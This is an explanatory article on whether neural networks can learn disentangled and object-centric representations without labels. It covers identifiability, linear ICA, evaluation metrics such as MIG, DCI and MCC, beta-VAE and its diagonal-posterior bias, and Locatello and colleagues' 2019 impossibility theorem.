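# Unsupervised disentangled and object-centric representations: whether they can be achieved

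## What a disentangled or object-centric representation is

In machine learning, a representation is the set of numbers a model computes from its raw input. In a disentangled representation, each number changes with one underlying property of the data, such as an object's size or its horizontal position, but not with the others. An object-centric representation divides the numbers into parts, each describing one object in the scene. Since at least the early 1990s, researchers have tried to get neural networks to find such representations unsupervised, that is, from raw data without labels for the properties or objects.

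Disentanglement has no single accepted formal definition (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*). Most proposals are based on the intuition that a change in one underlying property should change one number in the representation.

### One scene described three ways

A 64-by-64-pixel colour picture of a red ball and a blue box on a table is a list of 12,288 numbers. The list contains everything visible in the picture, but no single number represents the ball. If the ball rolls to the right, hundreds of the numbers change.

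A network could compress the picture into a much shorter list. Suppose the ball is 2 units from the left edge and the box is 6, and the network stores the sum of the two positions, 8, and the distance between them, 4. Anyone who knows how the stored numbers were calculated can work out both positions, so the compression has preserved them. But if the ball moves one unit to the right, both stored numbers change, to 9 and 3, so the pair is entangled. A real network usually mixes many more properties, in a more complicated way that we don't know.

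A person would more likely write down a table:

| Object | Shape | Colour | Horizontal position | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ball | red | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | box | blue | 6 | 2 |

Now pushing the ball changes one cell. The separate columns make the table disentangled and the separate rows make it object-centric. A model can have either feature without the other. It might give each object its own vector but mix colour with width within it, or it might keep ball position and box position as separate entries in one flat list that isn't grouped by object. The flat list becomes awkward when a third object appears, or when the scene holds two identical balls and there is no rule for which ball belongs to which entry. Object-centric models therefore tend to use slots, which are vectors that are each meant to describe one object and can be reordered without changing the meaning.

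### Factors, latent variables and harmless differences

An underlying property that changes across the data is usually called a factor of variation. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, describe the standard picture of where data come from. Nature, or the programmer of a data set, first draws values for the factors, *z*. A function *g*, the generator, then turns them into an observation, *x* = *g*(*z*). In the table scene, *g* renders the two objects as pixels. The learner receives only *x*, so it needs an encoder, a function *f* that maps *x* to latent variables. These are numbers inside the model that are not directly observed and that describe or generate the data. Researchers hope that they match the factors.

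An autoencoder is the most common way to train an encoder without labels. The encoder compresses the image into a few latent variables, a second network called the decoder rebuilds the image from them, and training adjusts both to reduce the difference between the original and the copy. The decoder serves as the generator. Making good copies is not enough to produce disentanglement, because a decoder can rebuild the table scene just as well from the sum and the distance as from the two positions. If training ends up with the positions, an inductive bias must have led it there. An inductive bias is anything in a model or its training that favors some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. Examples include a penalty on the latent variables, a limit on what the decoder can compute, and a division of the latent variables into slots.

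Identifiability is the property that ideal training on unlimited data yields the same latent variables every time, up to harmless changes. Joshi and colleagues describe these changes using the combined function *f*(*g*(*z*)), in which the generator *g* is followed by the encoder *f*. This function maps the true factors to the latent variables, and an identifiability claim specifies what kind of function it can be. Their example is a heated resistor in a circuit, described by temperature *T*, resistance *R*, current *I* and voltage *V*. An encoder that returned 2*T*, −*R*, 0.5*I* and 3*V* would have changed only the scales and one sign, which is harmless, as is reordering the variables. An encoder that returned *R*³ in place of *R* would have changed the scale nonlinearly, but each variable would still depend on only one factor. If every output were a weighted sum of all four quantities, a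 linear calculation could still recover them, but no single variable would be meaningful by itself.

A definition of disentanglement has to allow any order and sign for the learned variables, because nothing in the data determines them. *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an object's horizontal coordinate, which could increase from left to right or from right to left. There is no good reason to prefer either direction.

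Nelson and colleagues also distinguish two properties that researchers often conflate. Statistical identifiability means that every ideal training run gives the same representation, up to some simple transformation. Structural identifiability means that this representation also matches the factors that generated the data. An autoencoder that returned the sum and the distance on every run would be statistically identifiable but not structurally identifiable, because it would have no variable for the ball.

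Another difficulty with the circuit is that its true factors depend partly on how we describe it. Resistance depends on temperature, and voltage is current times resistance, so the four quantities have only two degrees of freedom. A learner that kept just *T* and *I* would lose no information, but one that also kept *V* would be right too. Joshi and colleagues conclude that the appropriate level of description depends on what the representation is for, and that nobody can determine it from the representation alone. In a synthetic data set, the programmer has already made this choice.

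### Linear independent component analysis

Unsupervised recovery provably works in a classic case, linear independent component analysis (ICA). *Independent Component Analysis* (Hyvärinen and Oja, 1999) introduces it with the example of two people speaking at the same time in a room with two microphones. Each microphone records a weighted sum of the two voices, with unknown weights. Linear ICA looks for a recombination of the recordings whose outputs are statistically independent, meaning that the value of one gives no information about the value of the other. If the voices are independent and at most one has a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, the only recombinations that achieve this return the original voices, up to order and scale.

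The condition on Gaussian sources has a geometric reason. Two independent Gaussian sources of equal spread, plotted against each other, form a round cloud whose density depends only on the distance from the centre. Rotating the cloud leaves it unchanged, and the rotated mixtures are as independent as the sources were, so the original axes cannot be recovered from the data. Two independent sources spread evenly over equal ranges fill a square instead. If the square is rotated by 45 degrees, an extreme value on one axis forces the value on the other towards the middle, and this dependence shows that the sources have been mixed. A single Gaussian source causes no trouble, because there is no second one with which it could form a round cloud.

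In practice, ICA algorithms search for the least Gaussian outputs because, as the lecture notes *Non-Gaussianity is Independence* explain, a mixture of independent sources is closer to a Gaussian than the sources are. Hyvärinen (2013), in *Independent component analysis*, regards the assumption of non-Gaussianity as the fundamental difference between ICA and classical multivariate statistics, and as the reason ICA can identify the original components.

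Images are not weighted sums of their factors. For example, a ball that moves in front of a box hides part of it, which no linear formula can describe. The guarantee fails for nonlinear generators in general, and Locatello and colleagues prove that unsupervised disentanglement is likewise impossible without inductive biases. Linear ICA is still useful after training. Nelson and colleagues show that if an autoencoder's decoder roughly preserves distances, ideal training runs differ by little more than a rotation of the latent variables (and reflections and shifts, which matter less). ICA can then undo most of the rotation, leaving only the variables' order and sign undetermined. On several synthetic benchmarks, a plain autoencoder followed by ICA was competitive with some of the best existing methods. To conclude that the result matches the true factors, they need a similar assumption about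 the real generator, which is much harder to check than the assumption about the decoder.

### How researchers score the result

Researchers mostly measure success on data whose factors they set themselves. A popular example is dSprites, a collection of simple two-dimensional shapes in 6 sizes, 40 rotations, 32 horizontal positions and 32 vertical positions. Because researchers know the true values, they can compare every latent variable with every factor.

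Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, proposed the mutual information gap (MIG). It uses two quantities from information theory, both in bits here. The entropy of a factor is the amount of information needed to specify its value, and the mutual information between a latent variable and a factor is the amount that one gives about the other. For each factor, one finds the latent variable that shares the most information with it, subtracts the amount that the runner-up shares, and divides by the factor's entropy:

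MIG = average over all factors of (best mutual information − second-best mutual information) / entropy of the factor

Suppose the box is red or blue with equal probability, so that its colour has 1 bit of entropy. If the best latent variable shares 0.9 bits with the colour and the next best shares 0.2, the gap for this factor is (0.9 − 0.2) / 1 = 0.7. If both variables shared 0.9 bits, the gap would be zero, however well the network had captured the colour. Chen and colleagues chose the gap over the maximum alone because, when a rotation mixes the factors, several variables share a good deal of information with each factor, and the maximum can still be fairly high. Estimating the mutual information involves practical choices, such as how many images and bins to use. *Steering Training Trajectories in Diffusion Representation Learning* (2026) samples 10,000 images and cuts the range of each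 latent variable into 20 bins.

MIG can give a perfect score to a representation in which one variable mixes two factors, because it is computed for each factor separately. For example, one variable might have four levels, for small red, large red, small blue and large blue, while all the other variables are noise. That variable determines both colour and size completely, and no other variable shares any information with either, so the MIG is 1.

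*A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations* (Eastwood and Williams, 2018) introduced the DCI scores for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness, which detect this case. To compute them, one trains a probe, a separate small predictor, to predict the true factors from the latent variables, and records how much each variable contributes to the prediction of each factor. Disentanglement is high when each variable matters for only one factor, completeness is high when each factor depends on only one variable, and informativeness is high when the predictions are accurate. The four-level variable contributes equally to colour and size, so disentanglement is 0 and completeness is 1.

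The disentanglement score of a variable is 1 minus the entropy of its contributions, scaled so that an even spread over all factors gives 0. In a data set with two factors, a variable whose importance is split 90% to 10% between them scores only about 0.53. Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022), in *DCI-ES*, connect these scores to identifiability. When all three scores equal 1, the numbers of variables and factors agree, and the measure of importance is suitable, the representation matches the factors up to order and a separate, possibly nonlinear, rescaling of each variable. They also note that an evenly mixed linear combination gets the worst possible disentanglement score even though a linear probe recovers every factor from it perfectly. That mixture may be as good as the table of properties for a downstream program, but it is less useful to a person who tries to read it variable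 by variable.

Papers on identifiability more often report the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). It pairs each factor with a different latent variable, choosing the pairing with the highest total absolute correlation, and averages the absolute correlations over the pairs. MCC is quick to compute, but readers can easily overrate a score. For example, if two independent factors with equal variance are replaced by their sum and difference, each new variable has an absolute correlation of 0.71 with each factor, so the MCC is 0.71 even though the factors are thoroughly mixed.

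Joshi and colleagues tested MCC and the disentanglement part of DCI on encoders that they built by hand instead of training, so any wrong score had to come from the metric. When the true factors were strongly correlated, MCC rose as high as 0.97 for an entangled encoder. An encoder that kept a single factor and dropped the rest scored 1.0, because MCC only counts matched pairs. Pure noise scored 0.83 when there were half as many latent variables as test samples. DCI disentanglement was inflated by extra latent variables, rising from about 0.42 to about 0.80 for a linearly mixed encoder as the number of latent variables per factor grew from 1.5 to 10. A high score is weak evidence of disentanglement unless the paper also reports the number of latent variables and samples used, and preferably the score of a random encoder.

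Object-centric representations need different scores, because we first need to check whether the model divided the image correctly. Slot models usually assign each pixel to a slot, so every slot has a mask. The foreground adjusted Rand index (FG-ARI) takes pairs of pixels from true objects and measures how often the predicted grouping matches the true one on whether the two pixels belong together. It is corrected for chance, so random groupings score about 0 and perfect agreement scores 1. Mean best overlap (mBO) finds the predicted mask that best fits each true object and averages the fits. Fit is the area the two masks share divided by the total area they cover.

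FG-ARI and mBO can differ sharply. Suppose the ball and the box cover 100 pixels each, and each slot's mask covers its object plus 100 pixels of the table. FG-ARI ignores background pixels, so it is 1, a perfect score. Each mask's intersection over union with its object is 100/200, so mBO is 0.5. Both scores measure only where the objects are, so a slot with a perfect mask may still hold a vector in which colour, size and position are mixed together.

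All of these scores require the true factors or masks, so researchers can measure whether an unsupervised method works only on data where these are known. Such data is mostly synthetic images and photographs that people have outlined by hand.

### Why anyone wants readable variables

Part of the interest comes from AI safety. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (revised January 2026), Steven Byrnes considers artificial general intelligence (AGI) built on principles similar to the brain's. He argues that more than 90% of the human brain by volume, including the cortex, starts out useless and learns everything it does within a lifetime. Byrnes is confident of this but does not present it as settled neuroscience, and he expects most evolutionary psychologists to reject it. If an AGI works this way, its world model, the part that predicts what will happen next, will grow huge during training.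 It will hold what he calls "a mountain of unlabeled information", which people will not be able to read because they did not write it.

Programmers may want the system to pursue a particular goal, such as Byrnes's example of curing Alzheimer's disease. That concept is at best somewhere inside the unlabelled structure, so it is unclear what code would refer to it. Byrnes doubts that inspecting the structure later will be enough. There may be millions of entries, some may be impossible to understand, and they will keep changing as the system learns. A developer who stops to examine them may also lose out to a more careless one.

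A world model with one variable per factor and one slot per object would partly solve this problem, because the programmer could point to a specific variable or slot. Byrnes's premises allow for such a model. He distinguishes learning from scratch from starting as a blank slate, since the architecture and learning algorithm are there from the start. In an artificial system, people choose both, and they might choose ones that lead to readable variables. It is unclear how much this would help with his example, since Alzheimer's disease is much more abstract than the colour of a box.

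Whether such a design is possible depends on three separate questions. The first is whether the factors can be recovered in principle, which is a mathematical question about identifiability. The second is whether training reliably finds them without labels, given finite data and an imperfect optimiser, which only experiments can settle. The third is whether people can understand what training finds. A theorem may guarantee recovery under ideal training while actual runs get stuck at a different solution. Runs may agree on a mixture that matches no factor. A variable may also track a real regularity that nobody has a word for, as could easily happen with the thousands of hard-to-describe habits that Byrnes attributes to a charismatic salesperson.

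## Beta-VAE on simple synthetic images

In *β-VAE*, Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017) changed one number in the training objective of a standard kind of autoencoder. Trained without labels, the autoencoder's latent variables then separated most of the factors in a set of simple synthetic images. Later work has largely replaced their explanation for this success with one that also predicts when the method should fail.

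### The variational autoencoder

The method starts from the variational autoencoder (VAE), whose encoder returns a range of values for each latent variable instead of a single value. Training on one image has four steps:

1. The encoder outputs a mean μ and a variance σ² for every latent variable. These define a Gaussian distribution over the variable's possible values, which researchers call the posterior.
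2. For each variable, the program draws a random number ε from a standard Gaussian and computes *z* = μ + σε.
3. The decoder rebuilds the image from these sampled values.
4. The program computes the objective below and adjusts both networks to increase it.

objective = E[log *p*(*x*|*z*)] − KL(*q*(*z*|*x*) ‖ *p*(*z*))

The first part, the reconstruction term, is the log-probability that the decoder assigns to the original image, averaged over the random draws. If the decoder assumes Gaussian noise on the pixels, a higher value means a smaller squared error. The second part is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another. It compares the posterior *q*(*z*|*x*) with the prior *p*(*z*), the distribution that the model assumes for the latent variables before it receives an image. The usual prior is a standard Gaussian, with mean 0 and variance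 1 for each variable and no correlation between them. The KL term is then a sum over the latent variables:

KL = ½ Σ (μ² + σ² − ln σ² − 1)

A latent variable with mean 0 and variance 1 for every image adds nothing to the KL term, but it carries no information about the image. One with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1 adds about 2.3 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Encoding a value more precisely increases the KL term, so the term limits how much information the latent variables carry. *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (Burgess, Higgins and colleagues, 2018) treats each latent variable as a noisy channel and the average KL term as an upper bound on the information all the channels together transmit per image.

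Beta-VAE multiplies the KL term by a number β:

objective = E[log *p*(*x*|*z*)] − β · KL(*q*(*z*|*x*) ‖ *p*(*z*))

With β = 1, beta-VAE is the ordinary VAE. With β = 4, an extra nat in the KL term improves the objective only if it raises the reconstruction term by more than 4 nats. The model therefore stores less information about each image, and the posteriors of different images overlap more. The decoder will sometimes receive a latent value that fits another image better, and the resulting error is smallest if images with neighbouring latent values look alike.

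Burgess and colleagues illustrated this with images of a single blurry spot that varied only in its two coordinates. An ordinary VAE spread the coordinates over four latent variables. At some points, a small change in one variable made the spot jump or produced two spots. With β = 150, the model used two variables, and a small change in either moved the spot smoothly.

In a second experiment, a simplified model received the true factors of simple shapes and passed them to a decoder through noise, while the permitted KL rose from 0.5 to 25 nats. Below 5 nats the model transmitted only position. Size followed at around 6 nats, then shape, and finally rotation. Position came first because a position error of a few pixels ruins the match between the reconstruction and the original. Since the model received the factors already separated, the experiment shows how much each factor helps the decoder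 reconstruct the image, but not that a VAE would find the factors itself.

### What beta-VAE found in dSprites

The shapes came from the dSprites data set, which Matthey, Higgins and colleagues (2017) describe as a unit test for disentanglement. Each image shows one white square, ellipse or heart on a black background, with no noise or clutter. The images vary in five factors: shape, size, rotation, horizontal position and vertical position. The set contains every combination of these exactly once, 737,280 images in all, so the factors are independent.

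Higgins and colleagues trained a beta-VAE with ten latent variables and β = 4. Two of the variables came to follow the object's horizontal and vertical position, and one followed its size. Two more together encoded its rotation, roughly as the sine and cosine. They did not identify a variable for shape, and they called the result good but not perfect. In an ordinary VAE with the same architecture, all but one of the latent variables mixed at least two factors.

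To measure the difference, they made pairs of images that shared the value of one factor and differed at random in the others. They encoded both images and took the absolute difference in each latent variable, averaged over a batch of pairs. A variable that follows the shared factor should differ little. A linear classifier then predicted from the averages which factor the pairs had in common, and its accuracy was the score. Beta-VAE reached 99.2%, against 61.6% for the ordinary VAE and 44.1% for an untrained one. DC-IGN, a competing method that used some labels, reached 99.3%.

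These percentages overstate how well the factors are disentangled. Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the perpendicular directions along which the data vary most, scored 84.9% on the raw pixels, although Higgins and colleagues note that its components do not generally match the factors. The classifier can combine evidence from several variables, so it doesn't need one variable per factor. In a recent replication on dSprites, *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer, 2026) reported 82% on this score for beta-VAE but a MIG of only 0.11.

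Another weakness is that β has to be tuned. Higgins and colleagues found that the variables were entangled if β was too low, or so high that the model could no longer transmit all the factors. The best value depended on the data and the number of latent variables. They used 5 for images of chairs, 20 for faces and 250 for photographs of celebrities. They suggest choosing β with the help of a few labels, or by varying one latent variable at a time and looking at the decoded images. Training is unsupervised, but both methods rely on a person who knows what the factors should look like. High values of β also tend to blur the copies and can make the model lose factors that change only a few pixels.

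### Penalties on total correlation

The blurring is a side effect of penalising everything in the KL term. Averaged over a data set, the term splits into three parts: the mutual information between images and latent variables, the total correlation of the latent variables, and the mismatch between each variable's own distribution and the prior. Total correlation measures how far a group of variables is from being independent. It is the KL divergence between their joint distribution *q*(*z*), pooled over all images, and the product of their separate distributions:

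TC = KL(*q*(*z*) ‖ Π *q*(*z*ⱼ))

*Revisiting Factorizing Aggregated Posterior in Learning Disentangled Representations* (2020) gives the total correlation of Gaussian variables as ½ (sum of the log variances − log determinant of the covariance matrix). Two such variables with variance 1 and correlation 0.8 have a total correlation of −½ ln(1 − 0.64), about 0.51 nats. Uncorrelated Gaussian variables have a total correlation of zero.

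In *Disentangling by Factorising*, Kim and Mnih (2018) argue that penalising the mutual information may be unnecessary and even undesirable. Their FactorVAE adds a penalty on total correlation alone to the ordinary VAE objective. They estimate total correlation by training a classifier to distinguish real latent vectors from vectors that combine entries from different images. Chen and colleagues' similar β-TCVAE applies β only to the total correlation, which it estimates from each batch of images without an extra network. On dSprites, both variants had higher average scores than beta-VAE on all five measures in the replication by Simon and colleagues. The DCI disentanglement score was 0.25 for FactorVAE, 0.30 for β-TCVAE and 0.19 for beta-VAE, though the results of individual runs overlapped. On a second data set, β-TCVAE again scored higher than beta-VAE on all five measures, but FactorVAE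 scored slightly lower than beta-VAE on two.

Kim and Mnih note that low total correlation is necessary but not sufficient for meaningful disentanglement. The penalty also may not make the dimensions of the final representation independent, because in practice researchers discard the noise after training and use the means μ. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, found that stronger penalties generally reduced the total correlation of the sampled values but increased that of the means.

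### Why the variables line up with the factors

Higgins and colleagues attributed their result to limited capacity combined with the prior. Because the prior treats the latent variables as independent, they expected a stronger pull towards it to favour independent factors. But the prior is a standard Gaussian, the round cloud from linear ICA, which looks the same after any rotation. Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018) work out the consequence in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*. Suppose one model has a separate variable for the angle of a face, its skin brightness and its hair length. A second model rotates the latent space so that every variable mixes all three, and its decoder undoes the rotation before drawing the face. Both models assign the same probability to the images. If the posterior can rotate as well, the VAE objective is also identical. A penalty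 on total correlation doesn't help, since a rotated standard Gaussian still has a total correlation of zero.

A restriction on the encoder breaks the tie. The encoder outputs one variance per latent variable and no covariances, so the posterior's covariance matrix is diagonal. In a plot of two latent variables, the posterior is an ellipse whose axes must run parallel to the latent axes. Burgess and colleagues had already suspected that this diagonal posterior mattered. Rolínek and colleagues proved, for a simplified version of the objective, that it favours latent variables with perpendicular effects on the image. They assume that its designers chose it mainly for computational convenience, which is why their title includes "by accident".

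A small linear case shows the size of the effect. Suppose a decoder has two latent variables and two outputs. The first variable moves the first output by 3 units per unit, the second moves the second output by 1, and each output carries noise of variance 1. From the prior and the decoder, Bayes's rule gives the exact posterior, which is the distribution that the encoder should match. Its precision (the inverse of its variance) is 1 from the prior plus the square of the gain:

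precision = diag(1 + 3², 1 + 1²) = diag(10, 2)

A diagonal posterior can match this perfectly. Now rotate the latent variables by 45 degrees and adjust the decoder to compensate. The model generates exactly the same data, but the precision matrix becomes

[[6, 4], [4, 6]]

The off-diagonal 4s mean that errors in the two variables are now correlated, which a diagonal posterior cannot express. The best diagonal posterior has a precision of 6 for each variable. Its KL divergence from the exact posterior is half the log of the product of the diagonal entries over the determinant, ½ ln(36/20), or about 0.29 nats. For an ordinary VAE, the rotation lowers the objective by exactly this amount on every image. Training can undo this reduction by rotating back.

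If both gains are 3, the precision is diag(10, 10), which no rotation changes, so every orientation is equally good. The diagonal posterior separates these variables because they differ in how strongly they affect the output, not because they are independent. *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures* (Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius, 2021) shows that for linear models this is the same as what PCA does.

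Beta-VAE gave horizontal and vertical position in dSprites separate latent variables, even though moving a shape one pixel sideways changes about as much of the image as moving it one pixel up. A likely reason is that positions are spread evenly across the image while the latent variables must roughly follow a Gaussian. To match the two distributions, the decoder has to make a small step in a latent variable move the shape a long way near the middle of the image and only a little near the edges. For a shape at mid-height near the left edge, a step in the vertical variable therefore changes the image more than an equal step in the horizontal one, so rotating the two variables into mixtures of each other would increase the loss.

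### From the linear case to real decoders

Reizinger, Gresele and colleagues (2022), in *Embrace the Gap*, extended the argument to nonlinear decoders. They use the decoder's Jacobian, the table of partial derivatives that says how much each output changes when each latent variable is nudged. It has one column per latent variable. As the decoder's noise shrinks towards zero, they proved, the VAE objective approaches the log-probability of the data minus a penalty:

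penalty = Σ ln(length of each column) − ln |determinant of the Jacobian|

The penalty is zero if the columns are perpendicular and positive otherwise. In the rotated linear example, both columns have length √5 and the determinant is 3, so the penalty is ln 5 − ln 3, about 0.51 nats. This is more than the 0.29 nats above because the loss grows as the noise shrinks.

A white bar on a black background gives a simple example of perpendicular columns. Moving the bar to the right brightens pixels at its right edge and darkens pixels at its left edge. Widening it around its centre brightens both edges. Multiplying the two effects pixel by pixel and adding the products gives zero because the edges cancel, so centre and width have perpendicular effects. One could also describe the bar by its left edge and its width. Widening it would then brighten only the right edge, so nothing would cancel and the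 effects would not be perpendicular. Both descriptions are correct and a person could understand either, but the diagonal posterior favours the first.

The proof requires conditions that ordinary use does not meet: as many latent variables as outputs, an invertible decoder, and an encoder flexible enough to find the best posterior for every image. It covers beta-VAE only when the decoder's precision is very large compared with β, and Reizinger and colleagues leave open whether common practice falls in that range. It also does not establish whether perpendicular effects determine the true factors uniquely, which is a separate question of identifiability.

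Experiments by Reizinger and colleagues suggest that the prediction also holds outside these conditions. They trained an ordinary VAE on images of simple sprites that varied in horizontal position, vertical position, size and colour. In the best run, each factor had a correlation of at least 0.93 with its own latent variable. During training, the match improved while the penalty fell. They had left out shape, which is discrete, and rotation, which causes problems with symmetrical objects. They suspect that the experiment succeeded because they chose data whose factors already have nearly perpendicular effects.

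### Taking the diagonal posterior away

Rolínek and colleagues tested whether the diagonal posterior is responsible for the model's advantage by letting the encoder output a full covariance matrix, so that the posterior's ellipse could tilt. On dSprites, the average of a score similar to MIG fell from 0.33 to 0.12, close to the 0.09 of a plain autoencoder. The decoder's columns also became almost as far from perpendicular as those of a random decoder.

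Simon and colleagues replaced the diagonal posterior with a normalizing flow, a network of invertible steps that can turn a Gaussian into a much more complicated distribution. They kept the rest of the architecture, the prior and the training procedure the same. A more flexible posterior can match the prior better, so if the prior were what separates the factors, the scores should have improved. Instead, all five of their measures of disentanglement fell on both data sets. The second data set, 3DShapes, consists of rendered images of one object in a coloured room. The DCI disentanglement scores, with standard deviations over 10 random seeds, were:

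| Data set | Diagonal posterior | Flexible posterior |
|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 0.19 ± 0.10 | 0.10 ± 0.03 |
| 3DShapes | 0.53 ± 0.30 | 0.18 ± 0.04 |

Results vary widely between seeds, so the size of the drop is uncertain, especially on dSprites. A flow also changes more than the covariance, because it adds parameters and allows non-Gaussian posteriors. The full-covariance test is a cleaner comparison in this respect, and it supports the same conclusion. Simon and colleagues note that normalizing flows trained directly as generators have the same pressure towards independent latent variables, yet do not generally disentangle. The prior may still contribute to disentanglement, but it is not enough by itself.

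### Changing the images instead

Zietlow and colleagues altered the data and left the models unchanged. They first trained beta-VAE many times and kept the most and the least disentangled results. They then trained a network to add a faint pattern to each image that made the images easier to rebuild from the entangled variables and harder to rebuild from the disentangled ones. The pattern depended only on the true factors, which stayed the same. On a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), no pixel changed by more than 0.1 in dSprites or 0.175 in 3DShapes. They trained new models on the altered images and, as a control, others on images with random noise of the same maximum strength.

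The average MIG scores on 3DShapes over 10 seeds were:

| Method | Original images | Altered images | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta-VAE | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.66 |
| FactorVAE | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| SlowVAE | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.60 |
| PCL | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.40 |

A plain autoencoder scored 0.06 on the original images, so the alteration removed nearly all of beta-VAE's advantage. Retuning β did not reliably restore it. Some models recovered under much stronger penalties, but mostly by shutting down latent variables needed to represent all the factors.

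PCL (permutation contrastive learning), which is not a VAE, was unaffected, which shows that the factors could still be recovered. It does, however, get extra information from the order of images in a sequence. SlowVAE also uses sequences, but its score still fell sharply. Zietlow and colleagues conclude that SlowVAE relies more on the local structure of the images than on time.

The evidence from dSprites is weaker. Beta-VAE's score fell from 0.23 to 0.07 on images altered with the designed pattern, but random noise alone lowered it to 0.14. FactorVAE's score fell further with the noise than with the pattern. Zietlow and colleagues think the noise hid factors that change few pixels, such as rotation.

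The experiment shows that two data sets can have identical factors and look nearly the same to a person, while beta-VAE separates the factors in only one of them. It doesn't show how often ordinary images would defeat this kind of model, because Zietlow and colleagues designed the pattern to do so. They say it is an open question whether photographs reliably have the structure that helps beta-VAE on the original 3DShapes images.

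## The 2019 impossibility theorem and its test on 12,000 models

Beta-VAE separates the factors only when its diagonal posterior happens to suit the images. In 2019, Locatello and colleagues proved that every unsupervised method depends on such a match between the model and the data. They also trained more than 12,000 models to test how reliably the leading methods worked and whether anyone could identify good models without labels.

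### The theorem and its construction

Theorem 1 concerns two or more factors that vary independently, so that their joint density is a product:

*p*(*z*) = *p*(*z*₁) · *p*(*z*₂) · … · *p*(*z*_d)

For any such factors, there are infinitely many functions *f* that turn them into new variables *z*′ = *f*(*z*) with these properties:

- *f* is invertible, so the new variables contain the same information as the factors.
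- Every new variable changes with every factor. In symbols, ∂*f*ᵢ/∂*z*ⱼ ≠ 0 for all *i* and *j*, at almost every point.
- The new variables have exactly the same distribution as the factors.

Suppose a generator *g* produced the images from *z*. A second generator, *g*′(*z*′) = *g*(*f*⁻¹(*z*′)), starts from the mixed variables, unmixes them and produces the same image. Since *z*′ and *z* have the same distribution, both generators produce the same distribution of images. An encoder that returns *z* is perfectly disentangled if the first generator made the data and completely entangled if the second one did. A learner that receives only the images cannot tell which generator made them. This problem remains even with infinite data, as Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*.

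The simplest case has two independent standard Gaussian factors, say the horizontal and vertical position of a ball. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives

*z*₁′ = (*z*₁ − *z*₂)/√2 and *z*₂′ = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)/√2

Two standard Gaussians have the joint density exp(−(*z*₁² + *z*₂²)/2)/2π, the round cloud from linear ICA. Rotation doesn't change this density, so the new pair has the same distribution as the old one. Rotating by 45 degrees gives a ball at (1, 0) the new coordinates (0.71, 0.71). A decoder that first rotates them back draws the ball at (1, 0), and the image is identical.

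Linear ICA escapes this problem by excluding a second Gaussian source, but that is enough only for linear functions. Two uniform variables fill a square, and a nonlinear function can mix them and still fill it evenly. Take a ball at (0.84, 0.50), where both coordinates are uniform between 0 and 1:

1. Convert each coordinate to a Gaussian one, using the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. This gives about (0.99, 0).
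2. Rotate by 45 degrees, which gives (0.70, 0.70).
3. Convert each coordinate back with the cumulative function itself, which gives about (0.76, 0.76).

The new variables are again independent and uniform, but each one depends on both of the ball's coordinates. If the ball moves straight up from (0.84, 0.50) to (0.84, 0.84), the new variables change from (0.76, 0.76) to (0.50, 0.92).

The general proof adds one step at each end, so that it works for factors with any continuous distributions:

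*f* = *G*⁻¹ ∘ Φ ∘ *A* ∘ Φ⁻¹ ∘ *G*

From right to left, *G* replaces each factor with its percentile, Φ⁻¹ makes the percentiles Gaussian, the matrix *A* mixes them, and the last two functions undo the first two. *A* can be any rotation or reflection without zero entries. For three factors, one choice has 1/3 on the diagonal and −2/3 everywhere else. All the other steps treat each coordinate separately, so the derivative of *f*ᵢ with respect to *z*ⱼ is *A*ᵢⱼ times a positive number, and therefore never zero. Infinitely many matrices meet this condition, and each entangles the factors in a different way.

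Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen published a closely related result about nonlinear ICA in 1999. They showed how to turn practically any data into independent variables. For example, one can replace each person's height with its percentile, and their weight with its percentile among people of the same height. The second percentile is uniformly distributed at every height, so it is independent of the first, whatever causes height and weight. Once nonlinear functions are allowed, independence alone is therefore not enough to identify the true sources. Locatello and colleagues regard the main new element of their theorem as the fact that it explicitly constructs a completely entangled alternative.

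### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem shows that no method can recover independent factors from unlabelled images for every possible generator. A method may still succeed on a particular data set, because real generators may have structure that it can exploit. Locatello and colleagues conclude that inductive biases are necessary in both the model and the data. The model must be biased towards one of the equivalent solutions, and the data must be such that this solution matches the true factors.

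Beta-VAE shows why neither is enough alone. Its inductive bias often leads it to the true factors on the original 3DShapes images, but the same bias led it away from them on the images that Zietlow and colleagues had altered.

The theorem covers only independent factors with a continuous distribution, though Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for dependent factors. It does not apply to the factors of dSprites, which take a limited number of values, but these factors have the same ambiguity. The data set contains every combination of values exactly once, so any reshuffling of the combinations leaves their distribution unchanged.

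The entangled generator *g*′ also contains a warp that *g* lacks, so an assumption about how factors shape the image might exclude *g*′ and keep *g*. Later theorems show that the factors can be recovered with such assumptions or with extra information from time or paired images. Simon and colleagues therefore argue that researchers need a more principled notion of a factor than statistical independence.

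### How much depended on the method

The theorem does not show whether the biases of existing methods suit the usual data sets, so Locatello and colleagues compared six methods experimentally: β-VAE, FactorVAE, β-TCVAE, AnnealedVAE (which gradually raises the permitted KL during training) and two versions of DIP-VAE (which push the covariance matrix of the latent variables towards the identity). They used seven data sets: dSprites, three variants of it with random colours, noisy backgrounds, or patches of Edvard Munch's painting *The Scream* behind the shapes, 3DShapes, Cars3D (images of cars) and SmallNORB (images of toys).

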